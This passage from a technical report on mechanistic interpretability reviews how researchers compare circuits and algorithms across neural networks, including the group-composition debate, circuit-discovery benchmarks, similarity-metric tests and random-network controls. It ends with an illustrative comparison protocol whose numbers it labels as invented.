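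Swaps between models should work in both directions. Suppose one network stores the number and colour of some objects, while another stores only the number. A map from the first to the second can succeed by discarding the colour, but no map in the other direction can supply it. Reporting the lowest score, as MAS does, keeps this failure visible.

Swapping in both directions isn't always possible, since neuroscientists can often record from a brain without being able to insert activations into it. For this case, Grant developed a version of MAS in which the activations swapped into the inaccessible network are trained to resemble recordings where the variable already had the intended value. This version worked better than stitching in a test that treated one GRU as inaccessible during training, though confirming the result required inserting activations into that GRU.

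A swap tests only the computation after it, so the late-layer swaps of Makou and colleagues were weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Swapping an intermediate variable, such as which name occurs twice in an IOI prompt, tests more of the mechanism than swapping the finished answer.

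## Comparing explanations at the level of the algorithm

An interpretability study can describe the algorithm a network uses, such as multiplying two matrices, instead of listing the network's parts. Overlap scores and angles can't show whether two algorithms are the same, so researchers need another criterion.

### Outputs, stored values and interventions

Two algorithms could count as the same if they give the same outputs, calculate the same intermediate values, or respond the same way to interventions. These criteria can conflict. For example, four programs each return the largest of three numbers, x, y and z. Each runs on (5, 2, 3), first normally and then with its stored value replaced by the one from a run on (9, 1, 7).

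| Program | Stored value | Output | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stores the larger of x and y, then compares it with z | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| B stores the larger of y and z, then compares it with x | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| C stores the larger of x and y, but takes its output directly from the inputs | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| D stores both x and y, then finds the largest of x, y and z | 5 and 2 | 5 | 9 |

All four programs give the same output on every input. A and C also store the same value, but C never uses it. A and D respond identically to every swap, although D only stores x and y for a later comparison. Interchange intervention accuracy misses this difference, as with the network that adds three numbers at once.

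The answer also depends on the level of detail. "Compare two of the numbers, then compare the larger with the third" describes both A and B. Sun and Toneva's definition requires choosing a level of detail in advance. At that level, two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

### Group composition as matrix multiplication

The best-documented dispute about an algorithm concerns small networks trained on group composition. A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the ways to reorder a row of items. The network receives two operations, x and y, and is trained to output the single operation xy, which is equivalent to y followed by x. The main experiments used S₅, the 120 ways to reorder five items, but S₃, the six ways to reorder three items, is enough to explain the argument.

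These networks have one hidden layer. Each neuron adds a number that depends on x to one that depends on y, then replaces a negative sum with zero (the ReLU function). It raises or lowers the logit of every possible answer in proportion to the result.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, argued that the networks use representation theory, which turns group elements into matrices. If the three items of S₃ sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle, every reordering is a rotation or reflection of the triangle, and so a 2 × 2 matrix. The proposed algorithm has three steps:

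1. Convert x and y into their matrices.
2. Multiply the matrices, which gives the matrix for xy.
3. For each possible answer z, multiply the result by the inverse of z's matrix and take the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries).

If z is correct, step 3 gives the identity matrix, which has a trace of 2. Otherwise it gives a reflection, with a trace of 0, or a rotation by 120° or 240°, with a trace of −1. The correct answer therefore gets the highest logit.

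In the S₅ network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, the traces for two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. The input weights used only 17 of 120 possible dimensions, exactly those that the two representations need. When they removed the part of the hidden layer that matched the main representation's matrix for xy, the loss rose from almost zero to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing (4.8).

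The multiplication is the weakest part of the account. The matrix for xy explained only 11% of the variance in the neurons devoted to the main representation, and Chughtai and colleagues did not work out how ReLU neurons could multiply matrices of this size.

### Group composition with cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and proposed a different algorithm. A subgroup is a smaller group inside the full one, such as the reorderings that leave item 1 in place. Its cosets divide the full group into sets of equal size, in this case by where item 1 ends up.

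Suppose a neuron in an S₃ network tests whether xy sends item 1 to place 3. The operation y sends item 1 to some place k, and x moves the item in some place m to place 3, so xy sends item 1 to place 3 exactly when k = m. The neuron can give places 1, 2 and 3 the values 1, 0 and −1, and subtract the value of k from the value of m. If the difference isn't zero, xy does not send item 1 to place 3. The ReLU sets negative differences to zero, so other neurons have to detect those. Nine such tests, one for each item and place, are enough to identify xy.

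Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on S₆. For more than 99.2% of neurons, they found a subgroup whose cosets explained some of the variation in the neuron's input, and usually almost all of it. Removing the neurons without this pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S₅ networks. They found no sign of matrix multiplication, except for a one-dimensional representation that records only whether a permutation is odd or even.

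They also explained why the logits had matched the traces. In S₃, the trace for a possible answer is always one less than the number of items it sends to the same place as the correct answer does. That number is 3 for the correct answer and 1 or 0 for the others. The trace is also one less than this number for the main representation in the S₅ network of Chughtai and colleagues. A high correlation between logits and traces therefore supports both accounts equally, just as programs A to D can't be distinguished by their outputs.

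### How the two accounts fit together

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) found structure that both earlier studies had missed. In the S₃ example, the values 1, 0 and −1 are the positions of the triangle's corners along a single direction. Each reordering moves the corners onto one another, so the neuron's weights come from the matrices. The weights are also constant on cosets, because all reorderings that send a given item to the same place also move its corner to the same place.

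Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's input weights have this corner structure exactly when they have both of the earlier properties, coming from a single representation and being constant on cosets. Neither property implies the other. The values 2, 1 and 0 are constant on cosets, but they don't average to zero, so they include a constant part that belongs to another representation. The trace comes from a single representation but isn't constant on cosets. It is 2 for the reordering that changes nothing and 0 for the one that swaps items 2 and 3, although both leave item 1 in place.

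The new account also explains how the neurons combine. A complete circuit for S₃ has nine neurons, one for each test, which all measure the corners along the same direction. Each neuron subtracts its output from the logits of answers that send its item to its place, and adds half its output to the rest. The correct answer then gets a logit of 2, and the other five get 0.5, 0.5, −1, −1 and −1. These values are the same for all 36 pairs of inputs, because the logits depend only on how each answer differs from the correct one.

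This also explained why the networks in the first study learned one of S₅'s two four-dimensional representations much more often than the other. The shape for the more common representation has five corners, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons. The other shape has at least ten corners and needs 100.

### Why interventions did not settle the dispute

Stander and colleagues tested their account by changing the networks and checking that accuracy changed as expected. Wu and colleagues repeated these tests on networks that add numbers modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the group of integers modulo 53 under addition has no subgroups except the trivial one and the whole group, so the coset algorithm can't work there.

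| Change to the network | Accuracy, S₅ | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the weights for x and y | 1% | 4% |
| Reverse the sign of the weights for x only | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Add noise with mean 1 to the neurons' inputs | 88% | 50% |
| Add noise with mean −1 to the neurons' inputs | 98% | 83% |

Every change had the same kind of effect in both groups, so these results are weak evidence for cosets. Stander and colleagues had put particular weight on the finding that replacing the ReLU with the absolute value reduced the loss, because the matrix account did not predict it. The loss also fell in the modulo-53 networks. Wu and colleagues explain the S₅ result by splitting ReLU(s) into s/2 + |s|/2. The s/2 terms cancel when summed over all the neurons, so using the absolute value doubles the logits, which makes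 an already accurate network more confident.

### Accuracy proofs

The measure that finally separated the accounts was how much accuracy each could guarantee. Wu and colleagues turned an explanation into a proof as follows:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate a lower bound on how far its correct logit exceeds the next highest.
3. Calculate an upper bound on how far the real network's logits could differ from the idealised ones.
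4. Count the pairs of inputs for which the first bound is larger than the second. The real network must answer these correctly.

A good explanation should make the proof faster than testing every input. In the S₃ circuit, for example, checking one pair of inputs is enough to verify all 36 pairs.

| Method, for 100 networks trained on S₅ | Mean guaranteed accuracy | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Testing every input | 100% | 2.20 s |
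| Corner structure | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| Cosets | 0% | Not reported |

The coset account gave no guarantee because it constrains the network too loosely. The values 1, 0.99 and 0 would distinguish the three places, as the account requires, but the neuron would barely respond to a mix-up between the first two. The account also places few constraints on the output weights. Wu and colleagues report no guarantee from the matrix account either, because it does not explain how the ReLU step works.

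A guarantee of 0% doesn't show that an explanation is false. Wu and colleagues wrote the proofs for both their own account and the rival one, and they acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been too strict. Their own account guaranteed close to 100% for about half the networks and nothing for most of the rest. In 45 of the 100 networks, they found that the neurons measured the corners along different directions or that some pairs of corners were missing. All the networks had both properties that the earlier studies described, so those descriptions apply to more networks, although they explain less.

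*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) complicates the modulo-53 control. It reports that networks trained on modular addition use approximate cosets to implement an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. (By the exact theorem, for example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5.) If networks also do this for prime moduli such as 53, the control rules out exact cosets but not a looser version of the coset algorithm. The matching results would then be less surprising.

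### A stable algorithm with changing parts

The dispute was over two descriptions of one kind of network. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for the opposite case, in which a network's parts change but its algorithm stays the same. They studied Pythia models over 300 billion tokens of training.

In the 160-million-parameter model, head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. The main successor head, which raises the logit of "Friday" after "Thursday", lost that function late in training, just as a head in another layer took it over. The model's performance on the tasks stayed stable.

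Tigges and colleagues measured three steps of the IOI algorithm at many checkpoints to find out whether the algorithm had changed too. For each step, they ablated the heads that should carry it out and divided the effect by the effect of ablating every head that could contribute. The ratios were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final step. In models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, they stayed stable once the circuit had formed.

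At each checkpoint, the researchers chose heads that behaved like name movers or the other expected types, so the results show that these types remained important but don't rule out a second route that accounted for much of the remaining effect. The algorithm also varied slightly with model size, since the 160-million-parameter model, unlike the larger ones, didn't use duplicate token heads. Tigges and colleagues studied only one family of models and warn that harder tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms.

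Sun and Toneva followed this up in 2026 with congruity, a score that compares algorithms without describing them. They made ten variants of each model by altering components outside its IOI circuit, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. If two models share an algorithm, a variant of the first should resemble variants of the second as closely as it resembles other variants of the first. Congruity is 1 if a linear comparison of activations can't distinguish the two models' variants, and 0 if it always can.

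Average congruity was 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, but 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier circuit studies, which found different IOI circuits in the two families. But the families also differ in training data and architecture, which could make their activations differ even if the algorithm were the same. Comparing two models from different families that are known to use the same algorithm would have been a useful control.

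Intermediate scores are harder to interpret. In the transformers built to check lists of numbers, four sorting procedures had an average congruity of 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with the procedures that look for duplicates. But GPT-2's next-word prediction had a congruity of 0.48 with its identification of parts of speech, even though few people would call those the same algorithm.

### Stating assumptions and auditing claims

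Two papers from 2026 propose changes to how researchers report and check such claims. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) proposes that every paper making a causal claim list its identification assumptions, the conditions under which its evidence would support that claim. Researchers would also have to test at least one assumption or say what result would count against it, and explain how their conclusions would change if it failed. For the IOI circuit, one assumption is that patching doesn't activate a normally dormant parallel pathway.

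The group dispute shows how this could help. Stander and colleagues' interventions were evidence that the network used cosets only if other algorithms would have responded differently. Stating that assumption would have encouraged researchers to test a group without useful cosets, as Wu and colleagues later did.

Lin and Liu's evidence that papers omit their assumptions is weaker than their argument for stating them. In ten papers that they selected, none had a section on identification assumptions, six discussed them partly and four not at all. Only one person coded these papers. Two people then coded 30 papers and again found no such section, but they read only titles, abstracts and publication details, which would hardly show whether a paper had one. The two coders also agreed poorly on whether papers disclosed their assumptions even partly (kappa = 0.26).

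Lin and Liu argue that such rules are not premature because authors could use any causal framework. They concede that the sections could become boilerplate and suggest that reviewers check their substance. The extra experiments are probably the larger drawback. They would be most valuable where defensible settings lead to different claims, as Mahale found for IOI.

Lan and colleagues, who use the group dispute as their main example, propose that review continue after publication. Researchers would post replications, negative results and partial results on a shared platform and develop guidelines from them. Software would record which assumptions and experiments each claim depends on, and alert people following the claim if any of these failed.

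They argue mostly from precedents, such as reporting standards for gene-expression experiments and the GRADE system for rating medical evidence. They have not yet tested the platform or recruited users. Checking other people's work takes time and brings little prestige, so they suggest public reviewing portfolios and credit for partial contributions. They respond to the objection that standards would restrict research by saying that the guidelines should be minimal and open to revision. They also warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

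The modulo-53 test might have appeared sooner on a platform, since it is a small result that doesn't need its own paper. A platform is less likely to have led to the reconciliation, which took 20 months from the first study to the third and depended on finding new structure in the weights.

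## Testing the metrics on cases with a known answer

Researchers can test a similarity metric on cases where they already know the answer. It should score high when two mechanisms are the same, low when they differ, and close to its chance baseline when there is no mechanism to find. Language models provide few such cases because nobody knows for certain which circuits they use. Researchers therefore build networks around a mechanism they have chosen, make changes whose effects they can measure, or use networks that have learned nothing.

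### Transformers compiled from programs

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. An instruction that works on each token separately becomes an MLP block, and one that moves information between tokens becomes an attention head. Each variable gets its own directions in the residual stream. Miller and colleagues compared ablations on a program that calculates the proportion of tokens so far that are "x". This program needs 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, one records whether a token is an "x", and one holds the proportion.

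Two discovery methods have scored perfectly on compiled networks. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) recovered the exact circuits for the "x" program and for one that reverses a list. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) reports a perfect score for identifying which parts of the attention heads belong to the circuit in four compiled programs. These were useful checks at the time, but they can't be used to rank methods that all score perfectly.

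Compiled networks are also much easier to analyze than language models. Most of their weights are zero, and each network performs a single task, so a method doesn't have to separate the circuit from anything else. Lindner and colleagues advise treating success on them as a minimum requirement.

They also produced a case that is harder to score. One of their programs sorts numbers by finding each number's target position and moving it there. They compressed the network that implements this program into fewer dimensions, training it to match the original's output at every layer. The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but the average cosine similarity between the two networks' layer outputs stayed at about 0.8. The original has a separate direction for each target position, whereas the compressed network seems to store the position as a single number.

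The two networks probably share an algorithm but not a representation. With n equally common positions, the CKA between their encodings is 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.5 for five positions and 0.33 for ten. Such scores would be a failure for a metric meant to compare algorithms but reasonable for one meant to compare representations, so a known answer applies only to a particular level of comparison.

### Trained networks with known circuits

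Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, wanted test networks that look more like ordinary trained ones. They released 86 small transformers, of which 85 implement compiled programs and one implements a simplified IOI circuit. For the programs, they did the following:

1. Assign each head and MLP block of the compiled network to a component in the same layer of a new network, which has spare heads.
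2. Train the new network to give the right answers.
3. Swap activations between runs at matching components in both networks, and train the new network to respond as the compiled one does.
4. Swap activations in the components outside the circuit, and penalise any change in the output.

Without the last step, components outside the circuit still performed part of the computation. Even with that step, setting their activations to zero affected the output. These components may supply a constant that later components depend on, and such a constant can't be detected by swapping activations between runs.

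Gupta and colleagues tested five discovery methods on 16 of these networks. They scored each method by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen circuit edge ranks above a randomly chosen edge outside the circuit. ACDC clearly beat subnetwork probing, an older method that learns which nodes to keep (p ≈ 0.0004), although earlier tests on circuits found by hand had shown little difference between them. EAP did poorly. EAP-IG was not significantly different from ACDC, and the paper concludes that it is equally good on these tasks. Sixteen networks are too few to support that conclusion, especially since the statistical test did not account for both methods running on the same networks.

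A good AUROC doesn't imply a high overlap with the true circuit. If a ranking of edges had an AUROC of 0.81 for a 200-edge circuit in a network the size of GPT-2 small, the average circuit edge would still rank below about 6,000 edges outside the circuit.

Results on these networks may not carry over to language models, because each network implements only one small algorithm and the training could favour some methods. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in their networks, possibly because they trained the networks until every swap gave the right output. Such small gradients could explain EAP's poor results, since EAP relies on gradients.

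The same training procedure could test similarity metrics. Suppose a circuit uses one head in a four-head layer, and a researcher trains two networks on it, choosing the head at random each time. The networks share an algorithm, but the head has the same index in both only a quarter of the time. A metric that compares heads by index would usually report a difference, while a metric for algorithms should report a match. To test whether a metric detects different algorithms, a researcher could use different programs for the same task, as Sun and Toneva did with their list-checking transformers.

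### Ranking methods by causal effect

In a real language model there is no correct circuit to compare with, so overlap with a reference can't rank discovery methods fairly. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), therefore scores methods by the effects of intervening on the model. It has one track for circuits and another for individual variables, and its four tasks are IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions, and school science questions.

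The circuit track scores a method over a range of circuit sizes. The researcher builds circuits containing 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% and so on up to 100% of the edges, measures the faithfulness f of each, and calculates two areas:

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk,  CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk,

where k is the proportion of edges kept. CPR (circuit performance ratio) rewards finding the components that help the model. CMD (circuit–model distance) rewards matching the model's behaviour, including its weaknesses, and 0 is the best score. These are the two scores that moved in opposite directions when Nikankin and colleagues filtered edges for IOI in GPT-2 small.

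Mueller and colleagues use a weighted edge count to compare circuits made of edges, nodes or neurons. A node counts as all its outgoing edges, and part of a node counts proportionally. For example, if an MLP block has 40 outgoing edges and a circuit keeps all of them but only a quarter of the block's output dimensions, they count as 10 edges. Circuits made of whole nodes scored badly, partly because each node adds so many edges.

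The table shows some of the results published in April 2025. The first column is the AUROC on a network with a known IOI circuit (higher is better), and the others are CMD scores on language models (lower is better).

| Method | Known circuit (AUROC) | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | Not run |
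| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.37 |

Exact patching had the best score on GPT-2 small but did worse than a random ranking on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest they may have used too few examples for this slow method, and note that it tests each edge alone. Gupta and colleagues had argued that a method that fails on their networks will also fail on language models. This result is a counterexample, though it comes from a single known circuit.

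CMD gives little weight to small circuits, the ones researchers usually want to interpret. If a method's circuits had a faithfulness of 0 with up to 1% of the edges and 1 with 2% or more, its CMD would be about 0.015, better than any score in the GPT-2 column. The full curve would show that the method fails on small circuits.

CMD also doesn't show whether two methods found the same circuit. EAP and both versions of EAP-IG scored 0.03 on GPT-2 small, but Méloux and colleagues found that equally faithful circuits in that model can share few edges. The benchmark is a good way to choose a discovery method, but comparing the circuits requires a separate test.

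In the second track, researchers submit a location for a variable, such as the position of the correct answer in a list of choices, and the benchmark measures IIA. DAS generally did best, and SAE features did no better than ordinary neurons. As a control, the track also swaps the whole activation. In Gemma-2's best layer for the answer letter, this control and DAS both reached an IIA of 100% on the simple multiple-choice questions, so a perfect score there doesn't show that a method has isolated anything. For the answer's position, DAS reached 96%, selected neurons 76%, the whole activation 69%, and SAE features 57%.

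### Whether representational measures track behaviour

Ding and colleagues tested whether three measures of whole-layer similarity respond to changes that affect behaviour (sensitivity) but not to other changes (specificity). The measures were CKA, Procrustes distance and projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), which gives more weight to the directions that account for more of a layer's activations.

The sensitivity test deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, starting with the smallest. A change counted as detectable once the metric placed the altered layer further from the original than it placed the same layer of a model trained from another seed. A linear probe also used the remaining activations to predict whether a film review was positive.

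| Measure | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Probe accuracy by then (80% at the start, 50% by chance) |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes distance | 85% | 70% |
| PWCCA | 55% | 75% |

CKA did not detect the loss of most of the information the probe used, as we would expect from a measure dominated by the largest components. PWCCA was more sensitive but failed the specificity test. It scored layer 7 in two models that differed only in their random seed as less similar to each other than layer 7 was to any other layer of the same model.

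Ding and colleagues then replaced these pass-or-fail tests with a correlation. They measured how far each layer or model was from the best-performing one, and correlated this distance with the difference in performance.

| What varied | Performance measured | CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Sentiment probe | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Seed and deleted components | Sentiment probe | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
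| Fine-tuning seed | Inference from misleadingly similar sentences | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Inference involving numbers | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

Procrustes distance was the most consistent, although no measure worked in the last test. In the third row, models fine-tuned from different seeds performed similarly on ordinary sentences but very differently on misleading ones, and all three measures partly detected this from activations on ordinary sentences alone. Some differences between seeds are therefore real, which complicates the original test of specificity. The first two rows are weaker evidence about behaviour because they rely on probes.

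*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) extended this approach to 24 measures and six tests, using text, image and graph models. No measure was best everywhere. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. The best measure for images was the Jaccard similarity of nearest neighbours, which takes the inputs closest to a given input in each model and computes the IoU of the two sets.

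The test closest to a mechanistic question is whether a measure can separate models that rely on different cues. Klabunde and colleagues added artificial shortcuts to the training data that matched the correct label always, sometimes or only by chance. They then checked whether each measure rated models trained with equally reliable shortcuts as more similar than models from different groups. In one image classifier, CKA separated the groups perfectly, scoring 1.00. In BERT, it scored only 0.38, compared with 0.64 for the best measures and less than 0.3 for chance. A measure that passes this test on image models may therefore do little better than chance on text models.

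Preprocessing also affected how well the groups could be separated. When some BERT models had learned from randomised labels, Procrustes distance separated the groups with a score of 0.86 if the layers kept their original scale, but only 0.49 if the researchers first scaled each layer to the same size. These tests used only the last hidden layer of classifiers, so they are little help in choosing a measure for a circuit in the middle of a language model.

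### Networks with nothing to find

A metric or method should also return a null result when there is no learned mechanism to detect. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. This happened because they had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" for any case in which a full analysis returns an explanation of a system that has no relevant mechanism.

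Its example is a BERT model with random weights. After the model processed 300 sentences from film reviews, several principal components of its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, at the usual 5% significance level. If a researcher tests 600 components, about 30 will pass by chance, and a standard correction removes most of them. A probe also predicted the sentiment better than chance, which is harder to dismiss. Even random weights give different words different activations, so a probe can presumably learn that "terrible" indicates a negative review, even though the model has learned nothing about sentiment. Researchers should therefore compare the probe's accuracy on a trained model with its accuracy on the random one, not with 50%.

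Different controls rule out different explanations:

| Control | What an equally high score would suggest |
|---|---|
| Random weights throughout | The inputs and architecture are enough to produce the score |
| Random weights in one block | The score doesn't depend on what that block learned |
| Random rotation of the activations | The score doesn't depend on the original neurons |
| Shuffled labels | The method can fit labels that have no relation to the inputs |
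| Partly trained model | The finding may predate the behaviour it is supposed to explain |

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the first control to SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model described each sampled feature, then used the description to judge whether highlighted words had activated the feature. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. As a further control, they gave the trained model fresh random noise in place of each word's usual vector, and the scores fell almost to chance.

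The random networks probably did well because their features were simple. Many fired on only one or a few words, which makes them easy to describe. In the trained models, features in later layers fired on a wider range of words. Heap and colleagues could therefore tell the two kinds of network apart by how widely a feature's activation was spread across words, even when the description scores were similar.

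When SAEs are compared by their feature descriptions, two random networks could match on a feature described as "the word bank", which would show only that the text contains that word. Checking whether a feature recurs across seeds may filter out some simple features. In a trained GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that descriptions of unstable features mentioned fragments of words more often than descriptions of stable ones (39% against 11%).

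Controls of this kind can't solve non-identifiability, because two incompatible circuits could both score far above every random network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the explanations that fit instead of picking one.

### A protocol for one comparison

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes GPT-2 small on legal documents and wants to know whether the model still uses the same edges for IOI. The numbers below are invented, but the procedure would work for most of the metrics in this report.

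1. **Fix the analysis.** Before looking at the results, the researcher chooses EAP-IG, one type of ablation, circuits of exactly 200 edges, and IoU. They also check that the circuits are faithful.
2. **Compare the models.** They generate 20 separate sets of prompts, use ten for each model, and find one circuit per set. The 100 pairs with one circuit from each model have a mean IoU of 0.42.
3. **Find a null of the same size.** Random edges would give an IoU of about 0.003, but some edges matter for almost any task. The researcher therefore finds 200-edge circuits for 20 unrelated tasks in the fine-tuned model and compares them with the original model's IOI circuits. The mean IoU is 0.12 and the highest is 0.20.
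4. **Find the rerun ceiling.** Pairs of IOI circuits from the same model have a mean IoU of 0.55 in the original and 0.49 in the fine-tuned version, for an average of 0.52. Two models with identical mechanisms could hardly be expected to score higher.
5. **Rescale the score.** The result is (0.42 − 0.12) / (0.52 − 0.12) = 0.75, where 0 means no more alike than unrelated tasks and 1 means as alike as two runs on one model.

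The null also gives a p-value, which is smallest when the real comparison scores higher than all B controls. That minimum is 1/(B + 1), so with 20 unrelated tasks it is 1/21, or about 0.048. The calculation assumes that if the mechanism had changed completely, the fine-tuned model's IOI circuit would score like the circuit for another unrelated task.

The next step is a positive control, which checks that the procedure gives a high score to an unchanged mechanism. The researcher could take the IOI network from InterpBench and train it further on new text while still enforcing the same circuit. Repeating the five steps, with a circuit size that suits the smaller network, should give a rescaled score close to 1. For a negative control, they could move one step of the circuit to another layer or, as Makou and colleagues did, use a network with two known rules. The unchanged circuit might score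 0.97, for example, and the altered one 0.60.

The last step is to compute a confidence interval. The 100 pairs aren't independent, because each circuit appears in ten of them, so the researcher should resample circuits rather than pairs. They draw ten circuits from each model and 20 unrelated tasks, all with replacement, then recalculate the rescaled score. They repeat this 2,000 times and take the range of the middle 95% of the scores as the interval. When recalculating the ceiling, they must leave out pairs made of two copies of the same circuit, because these always have an IoU of 1.

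If the interval ran from 0.66 to 0.84, the researcher could report that fine-tuning changed some of the edges but left the circuits much more alike than circuits for unrelated tasks. If the positive control had also scored 0.75, the researcher couldn't have distinguished the fine-tuned model's circuit from an unchanged one.
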